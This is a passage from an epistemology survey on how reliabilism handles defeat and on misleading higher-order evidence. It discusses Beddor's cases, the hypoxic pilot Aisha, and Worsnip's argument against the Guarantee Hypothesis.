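In *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, Beddor (2015) argues that the clause counts too many beliefs as defeated. In his example, Harry sees a tree in front of him and believes that it is there. Harry is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, an extreme sceptic in 1975, would have advised anyone to believe. He admires the Unger of 1975 so much that he suspends judgement whenever he realises that Unger would advise him to. He is not thinking about Unger now, but his ability to predict Unger's advice is a reliable process that is available to him, and using it would have led him to give up his belief about the tree. The clause therefore implies that this belief is defeated, although Harry has no reason to doubt that he is looking at a tree.

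A defender might require the other process to produce an attitude to the same proposition, since Harry's predictions are about Unger, not trees. Beddor responds by treating the prediction and Harry's obedience to it as a single process, which ends with Harry suspending judgement about the tree. This process never produces a false belief, because it produces no beliefs. If that seems insufficient for reliability, we can replace Unger with Shmunger, who has true beliefs about mathematics, physics and history and is a sceptic only about trees. Someone who imitates Shmunger will acquire many true beliefs and still suspend judgement about the tree. The defender could ask for reliability about trees in particular, but Shmunger's doubts could be limited to birches seen from a certain angle.

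Beddor's second case is meant to show that the clause also fails to defeat some beliefs that it should. Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening in the autumn, and he believes her. Later Victor, who heads the department, tells him that the department has cancelled the search for lack of money. Clarence hates Victor so much that he disbelieves everything Victor says, and no amount of reflection would change this. Victor's testimony surely defeats Clarence's belief. But no process available to Clarence would lead him to accept that testimony, so the clause leaves his belief justified, and he benefits from his prejudice. It would not help to count asking someone else as an available process, since there may be nobody else who knows, and the clause would then defeat any belief that some reliable acquaintance happens to reject.

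In *Reasons for Reliabilism*, Beddor now thinks a small change can deal with Clarence. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would not break if someone dropped it. Clarence may likewise have a general disposition to believe what people tell him, which his hatred masks in Victor's case. If the clause concerns what an available process is disposed to do, rather than what would happen if Clarence used it, his belief is defeated, but the change does not help with Harry.

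The clause also gives the wrong result when something defeats the defeater. Suppose a trustworthy aunt tells Jones that his parents invented the amnesia. He should then be as justified in trusting his memories as he was at the start. But his parents are generally truthful, so believing them is still a reliable process available to him, and using it would still lead him to drop his beliefs about his past. Under the clause, those beliefs are therefore still defeated.

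Richard Fumerton raised a further worry in 1988, which Beddor revives. Reasoning can lead a person to drop one belief only if it starts from other beliefs. Suppose a woman irrationally believes that red lights are shining on a wall, but goes on believing that the wall is red because it looks red. She should give up the belief about the lights. So an unjustified belief should not be able to defeat a justified one, and the clause must apply only to reasoning from justified beliefs. But this restriction makes the clause presuppose justification, which it was supposed to help define.

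### Monitoring, reasons and evidence

Some repairs to reliabilism deal only with Norman. Jack Lyons holds that a belief not inferred from other beliefs is justified only if it comes from a "primal system", roughly a part of the mind that develops through learning and innate constraints. Norman's clairvoyance has a stranger origin, it seems, so his beliefs seem to fail this requirement, but an alien whose species had evolved clairvoyance could be justified in relying on it. Beddor replies that an alien born without the power, who gained it from radioactive waste an hour later, seems no less justified than the rest of her species. In any case, the requirement does not help with Jones, because ordinary memory presumably meets it.

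Ghijsen (2016), in *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically*, argues that Norman's belief is defeated, and explains this in terms of properly functioning monitoring mechanisms. People do not accept every idea that comes into their heads, and a good monitoring mechanism should stop a conviction about the President that has no apparent source. This explanation could extend to Jones, whose monitoring mechanisms should respond to his parents' warning. But if proper functioning depends on a mechanism's history, a creature with no history poses the same problem for this account as for Peter Graham's account of perception.

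Another repair appeals to higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about one's own beliefs. Jones's parents give him grounds to doubt his memory of that year. On this proposal, he notices the tension and weighs their word against his memory, and this weighing replaces memory as the basis of his belief. If he weighs badly, the new process is unreliable and his belief is unjustified. But *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) questions whether a new basis must replace the old one. A man who has heard on the radio that it is raining might be so stubborn that he would never reconsider, even while looking out at a clear sky. What he sees then plays no part in sustaining his belief, so the proposal does not explain why the belief is unjustified.

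Beddor's own theory explains defeat in terms of reasons, and reasons in terms of reliability. An experience is a reason for someone to believe p if she has a reliable process available that is disposed to produce a belief that p, given that experience. Further reasons come from conditionally reliable inferences. Beddor combines this with John Pollock's theory of defeat, which distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, and an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think its grounds do not indicate that it is true. What Jones's parents tell him is at least an undercutting defeater, since it is a reason to think his apparent memories do not indicate what happened.

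Pollock also gave a procedure for deciding which reasons survive. Every reason is "in" at level 0. At each later level, a reason is in unless it is defeated by one that was in at the level before. A reason is ultimately undefeated if it is in at every level from some point on. With the aunt's testimony added, Jones's case comes out like this:

| Level | Jones's memories | His parents' story | His aunt's testimony |
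|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | in | in |
| 1 | out | out | in |
| 2 and above | in | out | in |

Without the aunt, nothing defeats the parents' story, so the story is in at every level and the memories are out from level 1 onwards. The theory also deals with Harry, who has no defeater because his ability to predict Unger gives him no reason to believe that there is no tree or that his eyes are misleading him.

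*Reliabilism and Defeat* contains the objection that reasons may not come in such separate pieces. Suppose a friend gives you an excuse for missing your birthday party, and later gives you a different one. Each excuse alone is evidence that she wanted to come, but the two together suggest that she did not. Another difficulty is that Clarence's disposition to trust testimony is only masked, whereas a worse person's prejudice might have destroyed hers. On Beddor's definition, nothing anyone told her would be a reason for her to believe it, so testimony could never defeat her beliefs. Most evidentialists would say that she has the evidence and fails to respond to it. Peter Graham and Lyons have a similar theory that refers to what available processes would probably produce instead of to reasons, and it faces the same question.

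A more direct repair is to add evidence to reliabilism. On Goldman's 2011 hybrid view, Jones's beliefs are unjustified because his total evidence does not support them, however reliable his memory is. Beddor credits Miller (2019) with observing that such views also handle the cases of the aunt and Harry. But the reliabilist must now explain, without epistemic terms, what it is to have evidence and for evidence to support a belief.

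She might say that evidence supports a belief if it makes the belief objectively probable. Juan Comesaña once held a view of this kind, but cases like the following led him to give it up. A trainee doctor sees a pattern of symptoms that only one disease can cause, but he has never learned about the connection. It seems wrong to say that his evidence supports that diagnosis. Beddor adds that this kind of support leaves some beliefs immune to defeat. Kilian is happy about his brother's promotion and believes that he is happy, but a distinguished psychiatrist argues persuasively, though wrongly, that he is really jealous. If Kilian's happiness is part of his evidence, the probability that he is happy, given all his evidence, remains 1 whatever the psychiatrist says.

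### Similar beliefs

*Reliabilism and Defeat* returns to the idea that a belief is justified if enough similar beliefs are true. Una and Bianca are on Mars with a reliable thermometer. Each takes a reading and believes it. Bianca then takes a second reading, which contradicts the first, and ignores it. If beliefs are similar whenever they have similar causes, Bianca's belief is as justified as Una's, because the reading she ignored did not cause it. The paper proposes comparing whole states of mind instead, including evidence the thinker has ignored. Most people who rely on a single reading from a good thermometer are right, but those who rely on one reading after seeing another that contradicts it are right only about half the time. The same reasoning applies to Jones, because among people whose trustworthy parents tell them that their memories of a certain year are false, those who go on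 believing the memories are usually wrong.

This handles defeat without mentioning evidence in the definition, but it leads to a problem that the paper describes as much harder. Suppose you think a man's remark was stupid only because you dislike him. You then learn excellent reasons to think so, but ignore them. People who have excellent evidence for what they believe are usually right, even when they ignore it, so by this definition your belief should now be justified. But you still hold it only out of dislike. If ignored evidence can remove justification, it is hard to explain why it can't also provide it.

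Evidentialists have a related problem, because nobody attends to all her evidence. *Reliabilism and Defeat* tests Feldman and Conee's rule that we may not base a belief on part of our evidence if the belief does not fit a wider body of our evidence. A teacher has information about all 40 of her students, 34 of whom are doing well. She picks ten at random, nine of whom are doing well, and concludes that the class is going well. Her conclusion seems justified. But if we add the other five students who are struggling, only nine of the fifteen are doing well, and this wider body of evidence does not support her conclusion. The rule therefore seems too strict.

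The paper proposes that reliabilists require a belief to pass two tests to be justified. Beliefs with similar causes must mostly be true, and so must beliefs that people hold in a similar overall state of mind. Bianca's belief fails the second test, and the belief based on dislike fails the first. A belief must also pass both tests for roughly the same reason. Suppose you expect a coin to land heads half the time because you think it is fair, and the first few flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. Your belief passes both tests because fair coins and alternating coins both land heads about half the time, but these reasons are unrelated, so the belief is not justified. The paper does not define exactly when two states of mind are similar, so the theory's verdicts still depend partly on judgements about particular cases.

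### Whether defeat turns reliabilism into evidentialism

A reliabilist could avoid these difficulties by denying that defeat exists. Some philosophers, including Williamson, think it is impossible, or at least rarer than most people suppose. They can still criticise Jones as a stubborn thinker while counting his beliefs as justified. He then faces no conflict, because reliabilism by itself has no evidential requirement for him to break. But the reliabilist would then be approving beliefs that look irrational, and would find it hard not to approve more of them. If Jones is justified in believing his memories, he can infer that his parents' story is false. He would be right, but he would have dismissed two trustworthy witnesses by relying on the very memories they had questioned.

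If the reliabilist accepts defeat, Jones's beliefs are unjustified and he should suspend judgement. This does not create a conflict either, because the truth norm forbids false beliefs but does not require true ones, so Jones can suspend judgement without violating it. The reliabilist must then explain in non-epistemic terms how evidence defeats a belief. Beddor's account in terms of reasons seems the most successful so far, because the same few principles explain the cases of Jones, Harry and the aunt. But it still relies on the idea of an available process, which Goldman left vague.

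Accepting defeat brings reliabilism closer to evidentialism, and the hybrid view requires a justified belief to be supported by one's total evidence. Beddor's theory could even be classed as a version of evidentialism with an unusual account of evidence, since evidentialists themselves disagree about what evidence is. Like Feldman and Conee's view, it allows evidence to defeat a belief, but it differs from theirs on what makes something evidence, and so on the demon's victim. For Feldman and Conee, her experience of a table is evidence that there is a table. For Beddor, it is a reason to believe this only if she has a reliable process that leads from such experiences to such beliefs. She has none if we measure reliability in her own world.

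A reliabilist who accepts that evidence can defeat a reliably formed belief accepts half of the evidential requirement, that no one should hold a belief their total evidence defeats. She can still deny that anyone must believe whatever the evidence supports. But if this prohibition conflicts with another requirement she accepts, the conflict is a problem for her as well as for evidentialists.

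## A pilot warned that lack of oxygen may have spoiled her reasoning

Jones could suspend judgement about his childhood without breaking any requirement. A warning about logical reasoning is harder to deal with, because a thinker may remain sure of her premises after she stops trusting her conclusion. Christensen describes such a case, Logic in Flight.

Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane. Her co-pilot, whom she reasonably believes to be very reliable, tells her two things about some people's birthdays:

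- A: Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't.
- B: Either Kayla was born in May, or the twins Layla and Lola both were.

Aisha thinks this over and becomes very confident of a conclusion:

- P: Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was.

She is right that P follows:

1. Suppose that Karla was born in May.
2. Then, by A, Kayla wasn't.
3. Then, by B, Layla and Lola both were.
4. So if Karla was born in May, Layla was too, which is what P says.

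Aisha then sees from her instruments that she is at an altitude where she is likely to have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs moderately complex reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She has often made ridiculous mistakes in this state. Her co-pilot, an expert logician in an oxygen mask, tells her that A and B do not entail P. This is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about what her evidence supports or how reliably she is judging it, but in this case it is misleading.

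Suppose Aisha's credence is 0.99 in A and 0.99 in B. The probability that at least one of them is false is then at most 0.02. Since P is true whenever both are true, her credence in P must be at least 0.98 to obey the laws of probability. Given the warning, however, it seems that her credence should be much lower. Someone who knew A but had not worked out what B adds would think Karla and Kayla equally likely to be the one born in May, and would give P a credence of about 0.54. If Aisha lowers her credence in P to that level but keeps her credences in A and B, she breaks the laws of probability. If she stays at 0.98, she ignores strong evidence that she can't be trusted with this sort of problem. It would be absurd for her to conclude that the hypoxia can't have affected her because A and B really do entail P.

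### Whether her evidence still supports the conclusion

The evidential requirement tells Aisha to believe P if her total evidence supports it, and her total evidence now includes the warning. A simpler example suggests that the warning does not change how well her evidence supports P. In *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, DiPaolo (2016) describes a pilot whose plane can fly 20,000 miles on a full tank. The tank is three quarters full, Hawaii was 16,000 miles away when she set off, and she has flown 5,000 miles. She therefore has fuel for 15,000 miles and needs enough for 11,000, and a message about her oxygen supply does not change either figure.

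In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Smithies generalizes this point. Premises that entail a conclusion still entail it when we add further premises. Smithies holds that new information defeats the support that evidence gives to a conclusion only if it makes the conclusion less probable, given that evidence. News that a red light is shining on a wall meets this condition, because a wall that looks red under red light is less likely to be red than one that simply looks red. News of Aisha's hypoxia does not meet it, since a logician on the ground who heard A, B and that news would have no reason to doubt P.

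DiPaolo finds another difference between the two kinds of news. The red light gives you a reason to revise your belief that the wall is red, but no reason to revise a belief that it isn't red. The hypoxia warning would give the pilot just as much reason to revise her belief if she had concluded that she didn't have enough fuel. DiPaolo tentatively infers that such a warning is a reason to revise a belief without being evidence about whether the belief is true, which is a kind of reason that evidentialism doesn't recognize.

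Richard Feldman, a founder of evidentialism, argued in 2005 that higher-order evidence can defeat a belief by changing what the total evidence supports. His co-founder Earl Conee defends a similar view in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* (2021). He argues that a reasonable belief must take account of everything the believer knows about her access to the truth. If she has strong evidence that she is bad at assessing her grounds, she can no longer reasonably rely on them. From her point of view, they no longer support the conclusion, so she should suspend judgement.

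The disagreement is partly about the word "support". If support is a relation between propositions, as Smithies thinks, Aisha's evidence supports P, and the evidential requirement conflicts with the demand to heed the warning. If support depends on what the evidence indicates to a particular person, as Conee thinks, she can satisfy the evidential requirement by giving up P. But her evidence then strongly supports A and B without supporting what follows from them, so attitudes that fit it will violate the laws of probability. Conee's view therefore replaces the first conflict with one between fitting the evidence and obeying those laws, unless he denies that the laws are requirements on belief.

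### Standing firm

In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues that a belief can be justified even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. If so, Aisha may be justified in continuing to believe P.

The argument assumes that warnings like Aisha's always defeat beliefs. A belief is then justified only if it comes from correct rules of reasoning and the believer lacks strong evidence that it doesn't. Aisha's belief meets the first condition but not the second, so under one correct rule she should believe P, and under another she should suspend judgement. We could try to remove the conflict by ranking the rules, with the rule about warnings on top. But she might receive evidence against that rule too, or against the ranking, and would then need a further rule. We could instead use a single rule that covers every possible situation,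 which Lasonen-Aarnio calls an Über-rule, but it would be too complicated for anyone to follow. And if some rule has to hold regardless of the evidence against it, it might as well be the rule under which Aisha should believe P.

Aisha could keep believing P in two ways. She could dismiss the warning and conclude that she reasoned well, or she could accept the warning and still believe P, while thinking that her evidence probably doesn't support P. Lasonen-Aarnio allows the second response.

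The strongest objection to this view comes from Sophie Horowitz. Suppose Aisha solves twenty such puzzles at high altitude and stands firm each time. Since she believes each of her conclusions, she can check her answers against her beliefs, find that all twenty are right, and conclude that hypoxia doesn't affect her. This is a ridiculous way to test one's reasoning, but if she was justified in believing each conclusion, it is hard to say where she went wrong. A pilot who dismisses the warning reaches the same conclusion about hypoxia without the test.

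Keeping a belief despite such a warning also looks bad when a decision depends on it. In Smithies's version of the case, a pilot works out that he has enough fuel for a detour over the Grand Canyon, and then learns that he may be hypoxic. If he is still justified in believing that he has enough fuel, he should be able to rely on that belief and take the detour. Most people would call that reckless, even though he would land safely.

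### Lowering confidence

Those who think Aisha should lower her confidence disagree about why. Feldman and Conee think her evidence no longer supports P. Horowitz suggested in 2019 that her evidence still supports P but that she must set part of it aside. This view gives up the evidential requirement, because it says rationality doesn't require her to believe what her total evidence supports.

Adam Elga proposed a rule for cases of disagreement that can also be used to work out how confident Aisha should be in her answer. Under this rule, her credence that she is right should equal the probability that she would be right in such circumstances, judged independently of the reasoning in doubt. If pilots at her altitude get such problems right half the time, her credence should be 0.5. Feldman (2009), in *Evidentialism, higher-order evidence, and disagreement*, rejects special rules of this kind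 and argues that the only true general principle about disagreement is the evidentialist one.

Thomas Kelly objects that setting evidence aside makes rationality too easy. A pilot who botched the reasoning and then suspended judgement would end up with the same attitude as Aisha, and the mistake would no longer matter. Christensen answers that a person who does every step properly is still more rational than one who makes a mistake and later retreats. In *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, Whiting discusses the further worry that evidence of bias, wishful thinking and disagreement is everywhere, so people who always heeded it might have to give up most of what they believe. Christensen and Katia Vavova limit how much people must give up by requiring a person to revise only if she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Lacking independent reason to trust herself isn't enough.

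A more serious objection arises when the evidence is against the rule itself. Suppose Aisha believes that she should heed such warnings, and then a trustworthy philosopher tells her over the radio that this is a mistake. By her rule, she should lower her confidence in P because of the altitude, and in the rule because of the philosopher. But the rule was her reason for doing both, so once she doubts it, she seems to have less reason to do either. If she therefore goes back to trusting the rule, the philosopher's warning counts against it again, and she is in a loop.

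The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes several replies. Elga argues that the rule shouldn't apply to itself, because any fundamental method of forming beliefs must recommend itself. Christensen holds that the rule applies to Aisha whether or not she believes it. On this view, she should heed both warnings and stop there, since the rule doesn't require her to act on her doubts about it. This ends the loop but leaves her with attitudes she suspects are irrational.

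Lasonen-Aarnio aims a version of the objection at the Über-rule. In her example, a chart displays what this rule recommends in your present situation, and an oracle you have every reason to trust tells you that the recommendation is wrong. If the chart recommends belief, the oracle's testimony defeats that belief, so the supposedly perfect rule's recommendation is bad. Conee replies that a complete theory of justification would already account for the oracle's testimony. Once the oracle has denied that belief is justified, the theory implies that you should suspend judgement, so a chart that recommends belief misstates what the theory implies.

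Conee gives the analogy of a theory that identifies a simple proposition a person isn't thinking about. Showing her the proposition makes her think about it, but that doesn't refute the theory, because a correct theory would then no longer identify that proposition. He also points out that a theory can explain what makes beliefs justified without being a set of instructions, so it doesn't matter if nobody could follow it.

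Conee's reply works well for outright belief. The theories he defends imply that warnings can defeat beliefs, but don't by themselves settle whether they can defeat suspension of judgement. But someone who works with credences has no such neutral attitude to fall back on. An oracle could tell Aisha that 0.54 is the wrong credence too.

### Reasoning as an instrument

Lowering confidence also conflicts with Bayesian theory, the standard theory of how to revise credences. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield (2025) imagines a cargo pilot who begins with a credence of 0.5 that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She reads her gauges, reasons about the fuel and becomes confident that she can get there. Ground control then tells her that she has been hypoxic, and that hypoxic pilots do no better than chance at this task. Philosophers who favour lowering confidence say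 that she should return to about 0.5.

But before she boarded, a perfectly rational pilot would have had a high credence that she could reach Los Angeles, conditional on those gauge readings. She would not have thought that the state of her brain affected how far the fuel would go. According to Bayesian theory, people should follow the conditional credences they began with, so the pilot should ignore the warning.

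An obvious remedy is for the pilot to treat her reasoning as she would treat any other instrument. Suppose an instrument that reports whether p is true gives the right answer with probability r, whether or not p is true. If it reports p, your new credence should be:

(old credence × r) / [(old credence × r) + (1 − old credence) × (1 − r)]

When r is 0.5, this equals your old credence. If you began 0.8 confident that a wall is red, looked at it, and then learned that your colour vision is no better than chance, you should return to 0.8 by ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

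Schoenfield shows that it fails when the instrument is supposed to measure what is rational. To return to 0.5 in the right way, the pilot must begin undecided about what the gauge readings support. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that they make the probability of her having enough fuel 0.9 or 0.1. Her credence, given the readings, should then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. But if that credence is rational, the readings support neither answer, although the case assumes that they strongly support one. A pilot who realised this couldn't sensibly judge that they support her having enough fuel.

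Schoenfield suggests distinguishing a person's instantaneous credences, which she could report at once, from her reflective credences, which she would reach after careful thought. The pilot begins unsure what she would conclude on reflection. Once she has done the reasoning, she adopts its result as she would an expert's advice, but she stops deferring to it when she learns about the hypoxia, so she never has to doubt what rationality requires. Schoenfield offers this as a sketch of what people do when they heed such warnings rather than as a theory of ideal rationality. It may well describe how Aisha would come to doubt P, but it doesn't make that doubt consistent with her confidence in A and B.

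### Which process Aisha used

For a reliabilist, whether Aisha's belief is justified depends on how we describe the process behind it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 pilots start from true premises, receive a warning like hers and keep their conclusions. Of these, 100, including Aisha, are unimpaired and always right. The other 900 are impaired and right 20 per cent of the time, which gives 180 correct conclusions.

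| Description of the process | Correct conclusions | Conditional reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Sound deduction | all | 100% |
| Deduction after a warning | 280 of 1,000 | 28% |

Both descriptions fit what Aisha did, but her belief is justified only under the first, so a reliabilist has to choose between them.

On Comesaña's proposal, the process is believing P because of A and B. This is perfectly reliable, since P is true whenever A and B are. But an impaired pilot who reached P from the same premises by a muddled argument would be using the same process. The proposal picks out a definite process, but it gives the wrong result for deduction because it counts anyone who happens to reach a conclusion that follows from their premises as perfectly reliable.

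The two tests in *Reliabilism and Defeat* do better. Aisha's belief passes one test because beliefs with the same sort of cause are mostly true. It fails the other because people in a similar overall state of mind, including having received the warning, are right only 28 per cent of the time. Goldman's clause about other available processes might also count her belief as defeated. But we still have to decide which states of mind are similar. If we compare her only with warned pilots who reasoned correctly, the figure goes back up to 100 per cent.

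Evidentialists who adopt Elga's rule have a similar difficulty. To work out how likely she is to be right, Aisha must decide whether to consider all pilots at this altitude, trained logicians at this altitude, or people solving puzzles with only two premises. These groups may have very different success rates.

For reliabilists, the warning bears more directly on whether the pilot is rational. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* distinguishes evidence that a person is unreliable from evidence that she is irrational. A doctor, for example, may learn that a drug is making her overlook symptoms. On an evidentialist view, this is no evidence that she is irrational, because she may still reason perfectly well about the symptoms she does notice. Reliabilists tend to equate rationality with reliability, so for them the two kinds of evidence are the same.

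Even if sound deduction is the right description, reliabilism alone doesn't produce a conflict. Aisha's suspension of judgement breaks a requirement only if the reliabilist also accepts that people must believe what follows from their other beliefs, or that credences must obey the laws of probability.

### What coherence recommends

Coherence gives Aisha reason both to keep believing P and to give it up. P fits well with A and B, which entail it, but badly with her belief that her reasoning was probably impaired. The beliefs are consistent, since she might have been lucky, but she would have no explanation of how such reasoning got the right answer. On BonJour's account, unexplained anomalies lower the coherence of a system of beliefs.

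If she gives up P, her attitude fits her view of her own reliability, but she loses the connection between P and her premises. Credences of 0.99 in A, 0.99 in B and 0.54 in P also do badly on BonJour's criterion of probabilistic consistency.

She could remove that inconsistency by doubting the premises as well. If her credence in each of A and B were 0.77, a credence of 0.54 in P would be consistent with the laws of probability. But a shortage of oxygen in the cockpit is no reason to doubt what the co-pilot said about birthdays, and doubting it would fit badly with her belief that the co-pilot is reliable.

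BonJour has no rule for weighing these losses of coherence against one another, so coherence alone doesn't rank the options. He also requires a believer to have some grasp that her beliefs are reliable, which counts against keeping P. A coherentist who relies on this requirement agrees with those who would lower their confidence, but for a reason that has more to do with reliability than with how well Aisha's beliefs fit together.

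### Separating two standards

Several philosophers think each response gets something right, but by a different standard. According to Smithies, the ideal standard always requires people to proportion their beliefs to their evidence, so by this standard Aisha should believe P. A non-ideal standard takes account of what she knows about her limitations, and by this standard she should suspend judgement.

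Smithies illustrates the difference with Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate, who has been asked to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and finished on time, and worst if he accepted and didn't finish. He knows that if he accepts, he probably won't finish. In one sense he should accept and write the review, but in another he should decline, so the best rule to follow isn't always the best one to try to follow.

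According to Smithies, a person holds a belief in a justified way only if it comes from a disposition that is sensitive to what the evidence supports. Trying to follow the evidence and happening to succeed is therefore not enough. A pilot who ignores a warning about hypoxia would also ignore a co-pilot who had spotted a real slip in his arithmetic, so he has propositional justification for his conclusion but not doxastic justification. Smithies even holds that this pilot never knew he had enough fuel, even before the warning, because he was already disposed to ignore such warnings. A pilot disposed to heed them did know it, and loses this knowledge by giving up the belief.

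In earlier work, Schoenfield drew a similar distinction between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make. If you need to leave home at 10.30 but always run late, you should plan to leave at 10. Schoenfield assesses plans by how accurate they can be expected to make a person's credences. Smithies objects that when a warned pilot has an even chance of being right, the possible gain from a true belief might cancel the possible loss from a false one, so that standing firm would be no worse than suspending judgement. The objection is fair for outright belief, but it fails for credences if inaccuracy is measured in the usual way, as the square of the distance from the truth. A pilot with a credence of 0.98 and an even chance of being right has an expected inaccuracy of about 0.48, compared with 0.25 at a credence of 0.5.

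Horowitz objects that if we judge plans by their consequences, the best epistemic plan might be to eat a sandwich before doing any difficult reasoning. Smithies answers by counting only a rule's direct effects on how well a person's beliefs fit her evidence. Horowitz also points out that different people need different plans. A pilot who tends to panic at warnings might do better with a plan to ignore them.

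In a 2019 paper, DiPaolo develops a version that borrows the idea of a "theory of the second best" from political philosophy. Ideal norms describe perfection, and non-ideal norms help imperfect people get closer to it. Like Smithies, DiPaolo concludes that an ideally rational person would ignore higher-order evidence, while a non-ideally rational person would respect it.

Lasonen-Aarnio distinguishes between responding correctly to one's evidence and having good dispositions. If Aisha stands firm, her belief is true and is the correct response to her evidence, but she shows a disposition to ignore warnings, which will usually lead her into error. We can criticise her for this even though it did no harm this time. Williamson treats the demon's victim similarly, except that the victim has good dispositions and a false belief.

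On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, Aisha could know P while believing it unreasonably. Smithies doubts this. Fermat's Last Theorem is a necessary truth, so someone who believed it out of wishful thinking could not have been wrong, but they still wouldn't know it. Bad dispositions therefore seem to prevent knowledge even when there is no risk of error. This is a good objection to the view that knowledge is simply true belief that could not easily have been false, but Lasonen-Aarnio could reply that Aisha, unlike the wishful thinker, worked out her conclusion from premises that entail it.

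Christensen objects to views like Smithies's because they make it perfectly rational, in one full sense of the word, for Aisha to remain certain of P despite what she knows about hypoxia. Smithies says that an ideal thinker in her position might conclude that she had reasoned badly and been lucky. Christensen cannot see how it could be rational to be fully confident of something solely because of reasoning one believes is unreliable. He adds that separating the standards helps little, since Aisha still cannot satisfy both.

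### A conflict with a best option

In his chapter in *Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Normativity* (Schmidt and Grajner, 2026), Andy Mueller asks whether higher-order evidence provides evidence for epistemic dilemmas. Christensen thinks it does, although Aisha's conflict has a best option. She should lower her confidence in P, because brushing aside such strong evidence would be much less rational. But her beliefs will then have a real flaw, because A and B cannot both be true unless P is, however much oxygen she has. Christensen borrows a term from the moral philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who says even the best available action can leave a "residue".

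Christensen thinks that even if lowering her confidence is the most rational thing Aisha can do, calling it perfectly rational hides what is interesting about the case. We ordinarily explain why beliefs are rational partly by the logical relations among them, and if someone is sure of A and B but doubts P, her beliefs lack something that rational beliefs normally have. This doesn't mean that Aisha is to blame, since a person with delusions is irrational without being blameworthy.

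Nick Leonard asks what makes one response better than the other when there is no obvious way to weigh respect for logic against respect for a warning. He proposes that Aisha must satisfy as many of the correct principles as can be satisfied together, but that it is indeterminate which set of principles is correct, so neither response is definitely permissible or definitely impermissible. Christensen replies that lowering her confidence seems definitely better, and that standing firm seems more irrational the stronger the warning is. Philosophers also lack a formula for choosing between a simple scientific theory and one that fits the data better, but nobody concludes that such choices are always indeterminate.

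Christensen's description of the case depends on treating the laws of probability as requirements. *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, by Knoks, develops a "conflicting-ideals view", which gives up the assumption that the requirements of rationality are strict. If obeying the laws of probability is only an ideal, Aisha can fall short of it without breaking any requirement. This view has some appeal, because those laws demand complete confidence in every logical truth, even those not yet proved, and nobody can meet that demand. But P follows from A and B in only a few steps, and Christensen allows that Aisha may be able to see how. She would then fall short of the ideal because she took the warning seriously, not because she couldn't follow the logic.

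## A detective told that he has misjudged his evidence

In *The Conflict of Evidence and Coherence*, Worsnip (2018) uses misleading higher-order evidence to argue that a person's evidence can support attitudes that do not fit together. Aisha's warning raised a different question, whether she should keep a belief.

Mabel is training as a detective with her great-aunt, Miss Marple, who is famously good at assessing evidence. They search a mansion after a murder there and find nothing that points to any particular culprit. Mabel therefore suspends judgement about who did it, as she should. Then Miss Marple makes a rare mistake and tells her that the clues support believing that the vicar did it.

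Mabel's evidence now seems to support both of these attitudes:

- suspending judgement about whether the vicar did it, since the clues are as weak as ever;
- believing that her evidence supports the vicar's guilt, since an expert has told her so.

If she holds both, she thinks she ought to believe that the vicar is guilty but doesn't believe it. This violates the enkratic requirement, which forbids holding an attitude while believing that one's evidence does not support it. Philosophers call such a pair *akratic*, after the Greek word for weakness of will, because it resembles acting against one's own judgement.

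Silva's *Can Worsnip's Strategy Solve the Puzzle of Misleading Higher-Order Apparent Evidence?* (2018) describes the opposite kind of case. Watson's nephew is training with Sherlock Holmes and often misreads evidence. He watches a clear security video of the butler committing a murder. Sherlock, who has never heard of the video, tells him that the evidence supports the nanny's guilt. The nephew is too ashamed of his past mistakes to ask whether Sherlock has seen the video, and assumes that he has. The nephew's evidence seems to support both believing that the butler did it and believing that his evidence does not support this.

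### A ban on a combination

The enkratic requirement does not settle the dispute over whether Aisha should lower her confidence in P. As Hughes points out, it forbids only the combination of holding a belief and thinking that the evidence does not support it. The nephew could satisfy it by giving up his belief about the butler or by deciding that Sherlock is wrong about the evidence. The rule that people should follow their higher-order evidence is stronger because it specifies which attitude he should revise.

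Some philosophers think that a justified belief that one's evidence does not support p always defeats one's belief in p. If so, the nephew's belief about the butler loses its justification, and his evidence no longer supports an akratic pair. Worsnip replies that this does not help with Mabel, who has no belief about the vicar to defeat. Defeating her suspension of judgement would not be enough either, because having no reason to suspend judgement does not justify belief, even though someone with no reason to believe a thing may suspend judgement by default.

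### The Guarantee Hypothesis

According to the Guarantee Hypothesis, whenever a set of attitudes is incoherent, the person's reasons forbid at least one of them. This is plausible for contradictory beliefs, because the probabilities of p and not-p add up to 1, so no evidence makes both more likely than not. If all incoherence were like this, anyone who followed her evidence would be coherent, and an evidentialist could explain what is wrong with incoherence without separate coherence requirements.

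The hypothesis covers every possible thinker and body of evidence, so a single exception refutes it. Mabel is an exception whether her evidence requires both of her attitudes or merely permits both, because according to the hypothesis her reasons forbid one of them.

In *Higher-Order Defeat and the Impossibility of Self-Misleading Evidence*, Skipper argues that evidentialism and the enkratic requirement together rule out one kind of self-misleading evidence, provided that rational requirements never conflict. He distinguishes evidence that decisively supports an attitude, so that rationality requires it, from evidence that sufficiently supports an attitude, so that rationality permits it. Self-misleading evidence of this kind would decisively support an attitude while also sufficiently supporting the belief that the attitude lacks even sufficient support. Evidentialism would then require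 someone with this evidence to have the attitude and permit her to believe that she is not permitted to have it. The enkratic requirement forbids that combination.

Skipper adds that the two principles leave room for a weaker kind of misleading evidence. Such evidence permits an attitude without requiring it, and also permits the belief that the evidence does not permit that attitude. A person with this evidence can avoid the akratic pair by adopting another permitted attitude, so she is not in a conflict. But her evidence still permits each member of an incoherent pair, which is enough to refute the Guarantee Hypothesis.

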